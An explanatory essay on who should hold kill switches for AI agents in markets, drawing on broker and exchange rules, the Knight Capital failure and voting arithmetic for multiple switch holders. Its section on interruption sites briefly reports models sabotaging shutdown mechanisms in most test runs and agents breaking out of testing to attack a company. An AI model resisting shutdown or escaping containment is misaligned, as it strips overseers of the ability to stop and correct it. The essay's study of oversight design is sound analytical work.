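# Who should hold the kill switch in markets of AI agents

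## What a kill switch stops in a market of AI agents, and who could hold it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task over several steps, using tools and accounts, with little supervision. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of an agent that watches the level in a household's gas tank, finds the cheapest propane supplier and arranges the refill. An agent market is one where such agents search, negotiate, buy, sell or pay, often dealing with other agents. A kill switch is a way to stop one agent, or a defined group of agents, from acting further.

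Several parties could hold a kill switch. The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for. The deployer runs the agent, either as a product for others or for its own business, in which case it is also the principal. The model developer trains the AI model inside the agent and often operates that model as well. The marketplace is where agents meet and make deals. The payment provider moves their money, and may be a card network, a bank, a processor or an issuer of stablecoins, which are digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency. The regulator is a public authority with legal powers over some or all of the others.

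### What agents buy and sell

Consumers mostly use agents for ordinary shopping. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a count by the fraud-prevention firm Forter of orders on its merchant network around Black Friday, put the average agent order at $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Travel orders averaged $509 and food deliveries $119. Muse, an assistant Meta introduced in September 2026, placed 53% of the agent orders in the last full week of November, well ahead of xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

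Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 season, but growth started from almost nothing and people still place nearly all orders themselves. The agents' exact share is unclear, and two estimates differ by a factor of about 25. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives one order in 6,150, or about 0.016%. *美国黑五消费* (25号观察, 2026), a Chinese commentary that draws on Forter's data, gives 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value. The second estimate is also odd, because agent orders more than twice the usual size should make up a larger share of value than of transactions.

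Agents also buy from machines, and these purchases are far more numerous. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, reported more than 160 million agent payments on its Base network in June 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026). That is about sixty a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one. In business purchasing, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (2026) describes retailers' agents moving from recommending products to managing inventory and completing purchases.

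An agent can check out through a commerce protocol, such as OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol or Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, through which the store gives the agent access to its checkout. It can also fill in the store's web pages as a shopper would. The share of agent orders placed through store pages on Forter's network rose from 15% in early September to 80% in late November, after Muse arrived. For payment, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's instructions in signed mandates. Under x402, which Coinbase created, a web server responds to a request with a price, the agent signs a stablecoin transfer, and the server releases the data within seconds. An agent-bound token is a payment credential for one agent. It limits what the agent may buy, and the issuer can cancel it separately.

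### A purchasing agent in a loop

Suppose a food wholesaler has a purchasing agent. The agent's program runs on a rented cloud server, calls a developer's model over the internet, and buys from sellers' agents on an online marketplace. The wholesaler is both principal and deployer. One night the agent orders 400 euros' worth of tomatoes, fails to register the confirmation, and keeps repeating the order every two seconds.

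That makes 30 orders a minute, worth 12,000 euros. Each order is below the wholesaler's limit for a single purchase, and no one has set a limit on total spending. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by the lawyers Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues, notes that developers can write such limits, and limits on the rate of spending, directly into some crypto payments. The sellers' agents have no reason to refuse, because every order is for a plausible product, at the market price, from a customer who has always paid. An employee who notices after ten minutes finds 300 orders worth 120,000 euros.

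Stopping the wholesaler's agent may not be enough. Suppose it has also engaged a haulage company's agent to collect the goods. Trucks may keep leaving the depot after the first agent has been stopped. The line of authority from the wholesaler through its own agent to the haulage agent is called a delegation chain.

### Five acts under one name

People use "kill switch" for at least five different acts, and the wholesaler would get a different result from each.

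The simplest kill switch stops the agent's program. Once the wholesaler ends the process, its server sends no new orders unless something restarts the program automatically. The 300 existing orders remain in effect.

Revocation withdraws an agent's authority or credentials, so that others no longer accept its acts, but doesn't stop the program itself. The agent might keep trying to order tomatoes all night, and every attempt would fail as long as the sellers check that its credentials are still valid. A seller's agent that verified the buyer's credentials last week and stored the result will keep selling.

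A marketplace can exclude the agent. Amazon did this to a whole product in September 2026, when it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from shopping on Amazon.com, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Muse continued to shop elsewhere, and the wholesaler's agent could likewise move to a second marketplace and restart the loop there.

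The effect of blocking payments depends on the terms of sale. If sellers require payment before they ship, a block ends the damage almost at once. If they ship first and send an invoice due in thirty days, as is common between businesses, the goods keep coming and the block only leaves the sellers owed money.

The fifth act is a market halt, which pauses all trading in a market or product. It would stop the duplicate orders, but it would also leave every other buyer of tomatoes on that marketplace without a delivery in the morning. It therefore makes sense only when many agents are at fault or nobody can tell which one is.

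None of the five undoes a completed deal. Reversal is a separate remedy. Unlike a stop, it requires the seller's consent, or a rule that obliges the seller to take the goods back or the payment provider to return the money. Reversal also gets harder with time, especially after settlement, the final exchange of money for goods or assets. A card purchase may leave days for a dispute before anything spoils or ships, but with an x402 payment, the agent has already received the data it bought. With tomatoes, even a willing seller can restore only part of the loss.

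### Six sites of interruption

An agent runs in several places at once, and the legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, lists six where someone can interrupt it. The list rests on a distinction between the model, which only produces output, and the program, which is conventional software with access to the wholesaler's accounts. An order exists only once the program sends it.

Revoking credentials can work even against a model that resists being stopped. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. But a model's output has no effect until a program executes it, and a program without a valid credential cannot place an order, whatever the model produces.

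| Site | Who usually controls it | What goes on after a stop there |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as it generates output | Model developer | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| Tool interfaces, through which the program reaches shops and accounts | Deployer | The program, which may retry, switch tools or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The model, for its other users; any copy of the program that someone starts elsewhere |
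| The model's servers | Model developer | The program, with its latest requests to other systems still pending |
| The computing hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern who may acquire chips and not how they run |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Everything on other premises; a power cut may also destroy the logs |

The right place to stop the wholesaler's agent depends on where the fault is. If the model keeps issuing new instructions to buy because it sees no confirmation, stopping the model ends the loop once the program has worked through its pending instructions. If the program's retry code is resending the same order without calling the model, the orders would continue even if the developer withdrew the model everywhere. An outsider usually cannot tell which fault is responsible, but cutting the tool interface stops the orders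 in both cases, provided the cut covers every route to a seller.

All six sites are part of the agent's own system. In a market, an agent can also be stopped at the other end of the tool interface, where the marketplace can refuse its order or the payment provider can refuse its request for money. Neither needs access to the agent's servers to do so. Perez nearly makes this point in a footnote on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out during testing and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident revealed another site, the shared channel through which the agents communicated. In an agent market, the marketplace is such a channel.

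### The five possible holders

The table assumes that the principal also runs the agent, as the wholesaler does. A consumer who uses Muse can only change a setting in an app or cancel a card.

| Holder | What it can see | What it can stop | Who else stops with the agent | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Its own instructions, budget and stock | The program and the agent's credentials | Its own staff and systems that rely on the agent | Orders that sellers have accepted; settled payments |
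| Model developer | Requests to the model and the model's output, often without the business context | The model's answers to one customer, or to all | The customer's other agents; every customer, if it withdraws the model | Orders that the program has already sent |
| Marketplace | Both sides of every deal on its own venue, and little beyond it | The agent's access; trading in a product; the whole venue | Sellers who were counting on genuine orders; everyone, in a market halt | Goods in transit; deals on other venues |
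| Payment provider | Amounts, payees and timing across venues, but seldom what the buyer wanted | Payments from a card, account or token | Other purchases from the same account, unless the agent has its own token | Shipments on credit; final transfers |
| Regulator | Mostly what firms report, after the event | Whatever the law lets it order others to stop | Everyone within the terms of the order | Losses before the order; deals outside its jurisdiction |

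The party that knows most about the order is rarely the first to notice a problem. Only the wholesaler knows that it does not want 300 lots of tomatoes, but at three in the morning the wholesaler is asleep. The marketplace could spot the burst within seconds but could not be sure it was a fault, because a buyer stocking up for Christmas might also place many similar orders in quick succession. Perez finds the same mismatch in the law, where the actor with authority to halt a system may lack the technical capacity to do so, and the one best placed to recognize the danger may have neither the authority nor the capacity.

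Every holder needs a trigger, the event, threshold or evidence that sets off a halt, and any trigger will sometimes be wrong. The holder may stop an agent or market it should have left running (a false halt) or leave one running that it should have stopped (a missed halt). If the marketplace blocks a genuine Christmas order, the wholesaler has empty shelves and may sue. If it waits, the loop costs another 12,000 euros a minute. Immunity, which protects the holder from being sued over a decision to halt or not, would change which of these errors the marketplace fears more.

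Holders may also have their own reasons for stopping an agent. Bishop sees Amazon's block on Muse as part of a wider contest over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), the most valuable position in payments between businesses belongs to those who decide what the software may do. A kill switch gives its holder that kind of position, so a firm might want one for reasons that have little to do with safety.

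Financial markets have long divided comparable powers among separate institutions. A broker places orders for its customers and can refuse an order before it reaches the market. An exchange runs the venue where those orders are matched, and can exclude a participant or pause trading for everyone. A clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller after the trade and guarantees its completion, so it can lose its own money if either fails to pay.

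## How brokers and exchanges share the power to stop trading

A hedge fund that isn't a member of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) needs a member broker to buy shares there, and the fund's order travels under that broker's identifier. Once the exchange has matched the order with a seller, a clearing firm becomes responsible for paying for the shares and settles the trade through the clearinghouse. The broker and the clearing firm may be the same company.

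Each firm can stop the order at a different point. The fund can hold it back, and the broker can reject it. The exchange can refuse it on arrival, or cancel it while it waits in the order book for a seller. The clearing firm gets involved only after the order is matched, so it needs the exchange to stop further orders on its behalf. After a match, the fund owns the shares. It can sell them, perhaps at a loss, or hope that the exchange cancels the trade under its rules on clearly erroneous trades.

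Checks on orders before they enter the market should be the main defense against accidental trading, according to FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association. The trader, the broker or the exchange can run these checks, and American regulators chose the broker.

### The market access rule

Before 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, bypassing the broker's own systems. This was called sponsored access. Some brokers applied no checks to these orders, a practice known as naked access, and others relied on the customer's assurance that it had its own checks. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know about it and might have no way to stop it.

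The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The release gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In the two minutes it might take someone to notice, the algorithm would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

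The rule ended naked access by requiring brokers to check every order before it reaches an exchange. A broker must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders that look like errors or duplicates, and orders the customer may not place.

The broker must also keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It may buy the software from an outside company, but not from the customer or the customer's affiliates, and only its own staff may adjust the limits. The SEC reasoned that the broker takes on the immediate financial risk of every order and the legal duties that come with it, and that a customer running the checks on its own orders would in effect be "policing itself".

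Several brokers objected that the firm nearest the exchange often knows least about the customer. Orders may pass through two or three brokers, and the last may see only the pooled trading of another broker's clients. The SEC conceded in part by letting a broker assign some checks, such as surveillance for manipulation, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better. The broker must still control the financial limits itself, and it remains responsible for all the checks.

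NYSE argued for keeping responsibility in one place because an exchange must be able to hold a specific party to its rules on each order, and it can't stop to work out who the broker is acting for. A marketplace for AI agents would have the same problem with delegation chains, and it would probably be worse.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its failure came a year after firms had to start complying with the market access rule. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

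Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to trading venues. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, in time for an NYSE program for retail orders that began on August 1. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that flag switched it on again when they reached the eighth server.

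Power Peg originally used a counter to detect when a parent order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested Power Peg. As a result, the server had no signal to stop and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. The wholesaler's fault in the tomato example was similar, though much slower.

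The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back. The episode cost Knight more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's own staff had the first chance to prevent this. Between 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

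After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit wasn't linked to the router, so exceeding it didn't stop trading. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when volume was high. Engineers should have disconnected the router, but they looked for the fault while it kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

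According to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, NYSE also noticed, and its chief executive said it had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. The trading still went on for more than half an hour. Traders they interviewed were baffled that nobody at Knight had used an off switch.

Automatic halts did not help because they responded to prices. In the Industry Working Group's *SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012), a letter to the SEC, exchanges and other market bodies explained that prices had not moved far enough to trigger the circuit breakers for single stocks. They also could not use the rules on erroneous trades to reverse the episode. That description does not fit every stock, since the SEC found 37 whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume. Still, the clearest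 sign of trouble was how much one firm was trading, which the circuit breakers did not measure.

Knight later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The case also exposed a gap in the reasoning behind the rule. The SEC had put the broker in charge so that customers would not police themselves, but Knight was the broker and the faulty program was its own. Knight was therefore policing itself, and it failed despite a strong financial incentive to do it well.

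### The European duty to have a kill switch

European Union law goes further and requires a kill switch by name, at both the trading firm and the venue. The requirement comes from technical standards under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets. Standard 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every venue they are connected to. They must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order.

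This "kill functionality" would not have been enough at Knight, because it removes waiting orders but doesn't stop a faulty router from sending new ones. Other parts of the standard address this by requiring firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, and to cap the number of times a strategy can repeat. Once a strategy reaches the cap, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. A low enough cap would have suited Knight's fault better than any alert, since it doesn't depend on someone reading an email.

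The standard's rules for brokers are much like the SEC's. A client that trades under a broker's identifier must send every order through checks that the broker sets, separate from the client's own. The broker must also be able to stop all of that client's orders. If the client gives its own clients access, the broker must be able to tell their orders apart, though it does not need to know who they are.

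Standard 7, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), sets the rules for venues. A venue must limit how many orders a member can send per second and reject orders outside set bounds on price, value and volume. It must be able to suspend a member on its own initiative or when the member, a clearing firm or the regulator asks. The clearinghouse can also ask if its own rules provide for that. The venue's kill switch cancels a member's waiting orders after a suspension, or when the member is technically unable to cancel them. The venue can also use the switch without a request when the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders.

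### Who may press, and who may switch back on

The 2012 letter proposed that each US exchange track every member's exposure by adding together shares bought and shares sold short. A member that was $600 long in one stock and $400 short in another would have an exposure of $1,000. Knight's exposure reached $6.65 billion on that measure, though it was spread over several venues. The exchange would shut down a member's trading session when its exposure reached a set limit, and would reopen the session only after an authorized person at the firm had confirmed by voice. NYSE Euronext's *Self-Regulatory Organizations Response to SEC* reports that after a year of work the industry still had not agreed on a common kill switch for equities.

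Individual exchanges offer their own switches, which differ in detail. *Enforcing Kill Switch*, from the large futures exchange operator CME Group, describes a switch that can stop a single connection, a whole trading firm, or every firm that a clearing firm guarantees. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, blocking takes less than a second, though the cancellations may take longer. NYSE's terms are in *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC*, in a version that the exchange has since amended. *Kill Switch Control* and *Resetting Kill Switches*, both from the Chicago exchange operator Cboe, give the terms for its futures market.

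| Exchange | Who may press | What happens to waiting orders | Who may re-enable trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME Group | The clearing firm; the trading firm, if its clearing firm grants access; exchange staff | The switch cancels most of them, but not bulk quotes, and none while a market is closed or about to open | Whoever imposed the block; if several blocks are in force, each needs lifting separately |
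| NYSE | The trading firm; its clearing firm, if the trading firm has authorized it | The firm chooses whether to cancel them, block new ones or both | After an automatic block for exceeding a credit limit: the trading firm, and also the clearing firm if the trading firm has required its consent |
| Cboe (futures) | The trading firm or its clearing firm | Cancellation is optional | The exchange's trade desk, if a clearing firm imposed the block; any block lapses when the system restarts for the next trading segment |

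The last column matters as much as the first, because a trader who has lost access usually wants it back and may wrongly believe the fault is fixed. At CME, the trading firm can see a block that its clearing firm has imposed but can't lift it. Cboe's rule is weaker, because a block can expire when the system restarts, even if no one has repaired the algorithm.

Disconnecting a trader isn't a reliable substitute for any of these switches. If CME closes a trader's port, orders already in the book stay live unless the trader has turned on a feature that cancels them on disconnection, according to CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)*.

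NYSE and CME differ on whether the trading firm or the clearing firm grants the other the power to stop trading. NYSE offered controls to clearing firms because they bear the risk for the trading firms they serve, as it explained in the Federal Register (2019), the US government's journal of official notices. But it will act on a clearing firm's instructions only with the trading firm's consent, since the trading firm is the member that enters the orders. At CME, the clearing firm has the switch automatically and decides whether the trading firm gets one. WatersTechnology's *Industry Calls for Exchange-Based Risk Management Tools* reports that an industry working group likewise argued that the right to set checks at the exchange should belong to the clearing firm. CME's arrangement seems safer, because a trading firm that is about to fail has little reason to authorize its clearing firm to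 stop it.

In all these systems, the power to stop a trader belongs mainly to whoever lends that trader a name or capital, with the exchange as a backup. Under NYSE's rules, the exchange's tools supplement a member's own controls and do not discharge the member's duties under the market access rule. This arrangement gives the power to a firm that will suffer if it fails to use it. Knight shows that such a firm can still be incompetent, which is a good reason to have the exchange as a backup.

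### Who would be an AI agent's broker?

Some AI agents already trade through a broker. In May 2026 the retail brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents to its platform to trade shares and make credit card purchases, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026). The Information reports that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, and that some seem to use them more for research than for trading. Robinhood gives these customers spending controls and a way to disable an agent instantly (Robinhood, 2026).

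By the SEC's reasoning, the broker that carries the agent's orders to an exchange needs its own off switch, because a customer who held the only one would again be policing itself. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, seems to favor a similar approach. In its 2026 report, it names AI agents as a new risk and recommends that brokers build in safeguards and track what agents do, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. In June 2026, eight Democrats in Congress asked the SEC whether existing law was sufficient, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026).

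In their letter *Request for Information re Agentic Trading*, lawmakers Foster and Sherman (2026) warn that agents trained on similar data may make the same trades at the same time. A broker that checks each customer's orders against that customer's own limit could still approve all of those trades.

The comparison is weaker outside finance, partly because mistaken purchases are harder to resell there. Goldman Sachs agreed within days to buy Knight's unwanted shares at a discount, and Knight's final loss was about 7% of the combined size of its positions. A wholesaler with 300 lots of ripening tomatoes will probably lose a much larger share of what it paid. An exchange's kill switch cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones. Canceling is of little use where a seller accepts an order within seconds, so the switch would help mainly by blocking new orders, and it would have to do so early.

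Agents also don't stay on one venue, which is a problem in finance too. If NYSE had cut Knight off, Knight's router could have kept trading elsewhere. A CME clearing firm can block a trader only on the exchanges where it clears that trader's deals. But Knight's orders at least carried identifiers that tied them to Knight. An agent may shop at one store through the customer's login and pay another in stablecoins, so the two sellers have no common identifier to compare.

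The larger difficulty is that most agents have no broker. A broker lends its name and capital to the trader, sees every order before it reaches the market, and is independent of the customer. It's hard to find anyone in an agent market who fits that description. The wholesaler runs its own purchasing agent, so any checks it makes are on itself. A card issuer comes closest to lending capital, since it pays the seller first and collects from the buyer later, but it seldom knows what the agent is ordering. A model developer that doesn't also run the agent may not see the orders.

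For consumers, the deployer may be the best party to hold the kill switch. Meta is independent of the shopper and can check each order Muse places, although the money is the shopper's. When Amazon blocked Muse entirely, it in effect treated Meta as the responsible party, much as an exchange might cut off a broker and all its customers.

Stock exchanges have a responsible party for each order because they accept orders only from members. Anyone else who wants to trade has to find a member willing to take responsibility for their orders. An agent marketplace could likewise admit only agents for which an approved firm has accepted responsibility. But a web server that sells data to any agent that can pay in stablecoins has no members, and nobody has to vouch for its customers.

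## False alarms, missed dangers and the number of switch holders

Where no broker is responsible for an agent, several parties may end up with a switch for it. An extra holder may catch a danger the others miss, but may also stop a healthy agent by mistake. Whether extra holders help depends on how well they judge agents, how many must agree before a halt, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

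### Comparing holders

A good holder has to know that something is wrong, as the wholesaler would and a card issuer might not. It has to be fast, because losses can grow with every minute of delay. Its stop should be precise, so that it affects little besides the faulty agent. Anthropic had no precise option in June 2026, when a US order to bar foreign nationals from two models led it to withdraw them from everyone. The holder needs an incentive to use the switch well, which usually means it loses something both when it halts an agent wrongly and when it fails to halt one it should. It should be accountable, so that someone can demand its reasons, reverse a bad halt and make it pay for the harm.

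These tests apply to one holder at a time. Perez asks four questions about the arrangement as a whole: what can anyone stop, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts? On an escalator, the button stops the stairs, any bystander may press it, the danger is in plain sight, and nobody needs training to recognize it. With AI agents, control and knowledge are both scattered, so none of these questions has such a simple answer. The four questions don't cover incentives, but Perez points out elsewhere that the developer usually knows most about a model and also has an interest in keeping it running.

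### Five holders and two kinds of error

Suppose all five possible switch holders watch every agent, and each wrongly raises the alarm over 2% of healthy agents and misses 30% of dangerous ones. These rates are invented to show how the rule for halting an agent affects false alarms and missed dangers. Suppose also that the holders' errors are independent, so a mistake by the marketplace doesn't make a mistake by the payment provider more likely.

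If any one of the five holders can halt an agent, a healthy agent keeps running only when all five judge it correctly. The chance of that is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the holders wrongly halt 9.6% of healthy agents. A dangerous agent keeps running only when all five miss it, which has a 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, chance of happening.

If all five holders must agree, they wrongly halt only about three in a billion healthy agents (0.02⁵). But they miss 83% of dangerous ones (1 − 0.7⁵), because all five must recognize the danger. If any three of the five can halt an agent, they wrongly halt about 0.008% of healthy agents and miss 16% of dangerous ones.

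The economists Sah and Stiglitz analyzed this trade-off in the 1980s for organizations that approve projects. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) explains that an organization is a "polyarchy" if one approval is enough and a "hierarchy" if everyone must approve. The any-one rule is a polyarchy for decisions to halt.

Percentages can mislead here because dangerous agents are rare. Suppose one agent in a thousand is dangerous, so a market of 100,000 agents has 100 of them. Under the any-one rule, the holders stop nearly all 100, but also about 9,600 healthy agents. Only about 1% of the agents they stop are dangerous. People who see that many false alarms will probably start ignoring them, much as Knight's staff ignored their emails. Under the three-of-five rule, the holders stop 84 dangerous agents and only about 8 healthy ones.

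The best rule depends on what each error costs. If a false halt costs 100 euros and a missed halt costs 120,000 euros, as in the wholesaler's ten minutes, errors in this market cost about 990,000 euros when any one holder can trigger a halt. They cost 410,000 euros if two holders must agree and almost 2 million euros if three must. Requiring two is therefore best here, but the best number would change with the costs. A holder's threshold for acting also depends on which errors the law makes it pay for.

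### Holders that make the same mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that the holders err independently. If all five rely on the same alert feed without checking it, they will halt 2% of healthy agents and miss 30% of dangerous ones under any voting rule, the same rates as a single holder.

Holders with separate systems may still make the same mistakes. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models judging claims, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to trick questions. Their basic statistical model gives a judge's score on each case as √ρ·W + √(1−ρ)·ε, where W is a component all the judges share, ε is the judge's own component, and ρ is the correlation between judges. When they put the same question to one language model several times, ρ was typically close to 1. Between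 language models from different families, it was about 0.6.

The table applies a correlation of 0.6 to the market of 100,000 agents.

| Holders who must agree | Healthy agents halted, independent errors | Dangerous agents missed, independent errors | Healthy agents halted, correlation 0.6 | Dangerous agents missed, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 9,600 | 0.2 | 6,800 | 8 |
| Two of five | 380 | 3 | 2,100 | 16 |
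| Three of five | 8 | 16 | 760 | 27 |
| All five | 0 | 83 | 70 | 59 |

When errors are correlated rather than independent, the three-of-five rule worsens most, and the share of its halts that hit a dangerous agent falls from more than nine in ten to fewer than one in ten. At the same costs as before, the any-one rule becomes the cheapest, at about 1.6 million euros, because a second holder is very likely to miss whatever the first one missed.

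Adding more holders doesn't solve this. Li and Hai calculate that, at most of the correlations they measured between model families, a majority vote of infinitely many judges who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong 21% to 90% as often as a single judge. Their results come from test questions, whereas real holders each see different data, which should make their errors more independent. But agents trade too fast for people to watch unaided, and if holders buy their monitoring from the same few AI companies, much of that independence could disappear. A marketplace that watches for repeated orders and a payment provider that watches for unusual payees make a better pair than two holders running the same model on the same log.

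Li and Hai also found that ignoring correlation is less damaging than ignoring the harm each error causes. Choosing the voting threshold based on that harm, while assuming independence, achieved about four-fifths of the total improvement over simple majority voting, and allowing for correlation added the rest.

### Acting too readily and waiting for someone else

Under the any-one rule, the most alarmed holder decides whether to use the switch. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this kind of rule causes trouble even when everyone means well. In one of its examples, twenty nations could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and sprays.

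In the unilateralist's curse model, each party estimates the value of an action with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is halting an agent that should keep running, the halt's true value is −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single holder then wrongly halts the agent 16% of the time. With four holders, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

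Requiring all holders to agree to a halt creates the reverse problem, because the least alarmed holder can block it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a veto in the United Nations Security Council.

They suggest that the parties share their evidence, defer to a majority vote, or each demand more evidence before acting. In one version of their model, the best threshold for action rises from 0 with one party to 0.54 with two and 1 with four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online reply, stresses that the curse affects those who ignore their own fallibility and isn't a flaw in collective action itself. That is fair, but to set the right threshold, a holder has to know roughly how many others there are and what they can see. A payment provider may not know whether the model developer is watching the same agent.

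Another objection is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. They concede that history doesn't clearly favor their principle, a concession that *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. For a kill switch, the curse should also be milder than in the sulfate case, because a holder can usually let a healthy agent resume. But this could lead to a tug-of-war in which one holder restarts what another has stopped. CME prevents this by requiring each block to be lifted separately, though that also lets one stubborn holder keep a healthy trader out.

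Demanding more evidence before using a switch because others also hold one is uncomfortably close to waiting for them to act. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

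The benefit of extra holders can disappear if each waits for another to act. Under the any-one rule, five independent holders who each miss 30% of dangerous agents together miss only 0.24%. If each relies on the other four and misses 80% as a result, together they miss 33%, more than the 30% that one attentive holder would miss.

Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in 972 of them, including 340 in which someone could have stopped the system. The data don't show how often people were waiting for each other to act, and a database of harms leaves out many successful stops. Still, a switch that nobody feels responsible for is a common problem. Naming one holder who must act first, while leaving the others free to act, would keep the backup without giving everyone an excuse to wait.

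### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The arithmetic treats all five holders as equally good, which they aren't. Legal theory offers two ways to choose between them.

In 1972 the legal scholars Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed a test for strict liability, which makes a party pay for an accident even if it took reasonable care. Under the older test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, a court asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court ask which party was best placed to make that comparison and act on it, and they called that party the "cheapest cost avoider".

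In the tomato loop, the wholesaler should hold the switch, because a cap on total spending would have cost it almost nothing and nobody knows better how many tomatoes it can sell. The right holder depends on the fault. If a flawed model makes ten thousand customers' agents repeat their orders, the developer can fix or withdraw the model once, while the customers would need ten thousand separate caps. If a thief uses an agent to spend from stolen accounts, the payment provider is the likely candidate, because it can compare payments across marketplaces.

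Liability does little to deter a wrongdoer who is anonymous, bankrupt or abroad. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should instead hold someone else liable, such as an accountant who could have refused to approve false accounts. Kraakman set four conditions:

- Practicable penalties fail to deter serious misconduct.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to intervene.
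- They can block the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for a more obliging gatekeeper.
- The law can induce them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

A principal or deployer can hardly be a gatekeeper against itself. A regulator usually can't be one either, because an agent doesn't need its cooperation for each purchase. The other three each meet some of the conditions:

- A marketplace can detect many faults cheaply. It may also need a legal push to act on them, since it can earn a fee on every duplicate order. But an agent that it excludes can go elsewhere, as Muse did after Amazon's block.
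- A payment provider can follow an agent across marketplaces. It often bears fraud losses already, so it needs less of a push, but it seldom knows what the buyer wanted.
- A model developer can cut off a customer, who may then switch to another company's model.

The payment provider seems best placed to hold the switch for fraud, unless the thief can move to a form of payment that nobody checks. The marketplace is well placed to handle visible faults such as loops, where the principal usually isn't trying to evade anyone.

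*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it to the direct liability of individuals and firms deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and that this is hard to establish. Theorists have also mostly imagined a single gatekeeper. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law review article on securities fraud, points out that several usually work on the same deal and depend on one another. In an agent market, the marketplace and the payment provider might each relax their checks because the other has some.

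### Failure, abuse and attack

A kill switch with one holder can be a single point of failure, abuse or attack. If the switch doesn't work, nothing else stops the agent. The holder may also misuse the switch, or an impostor may press it.

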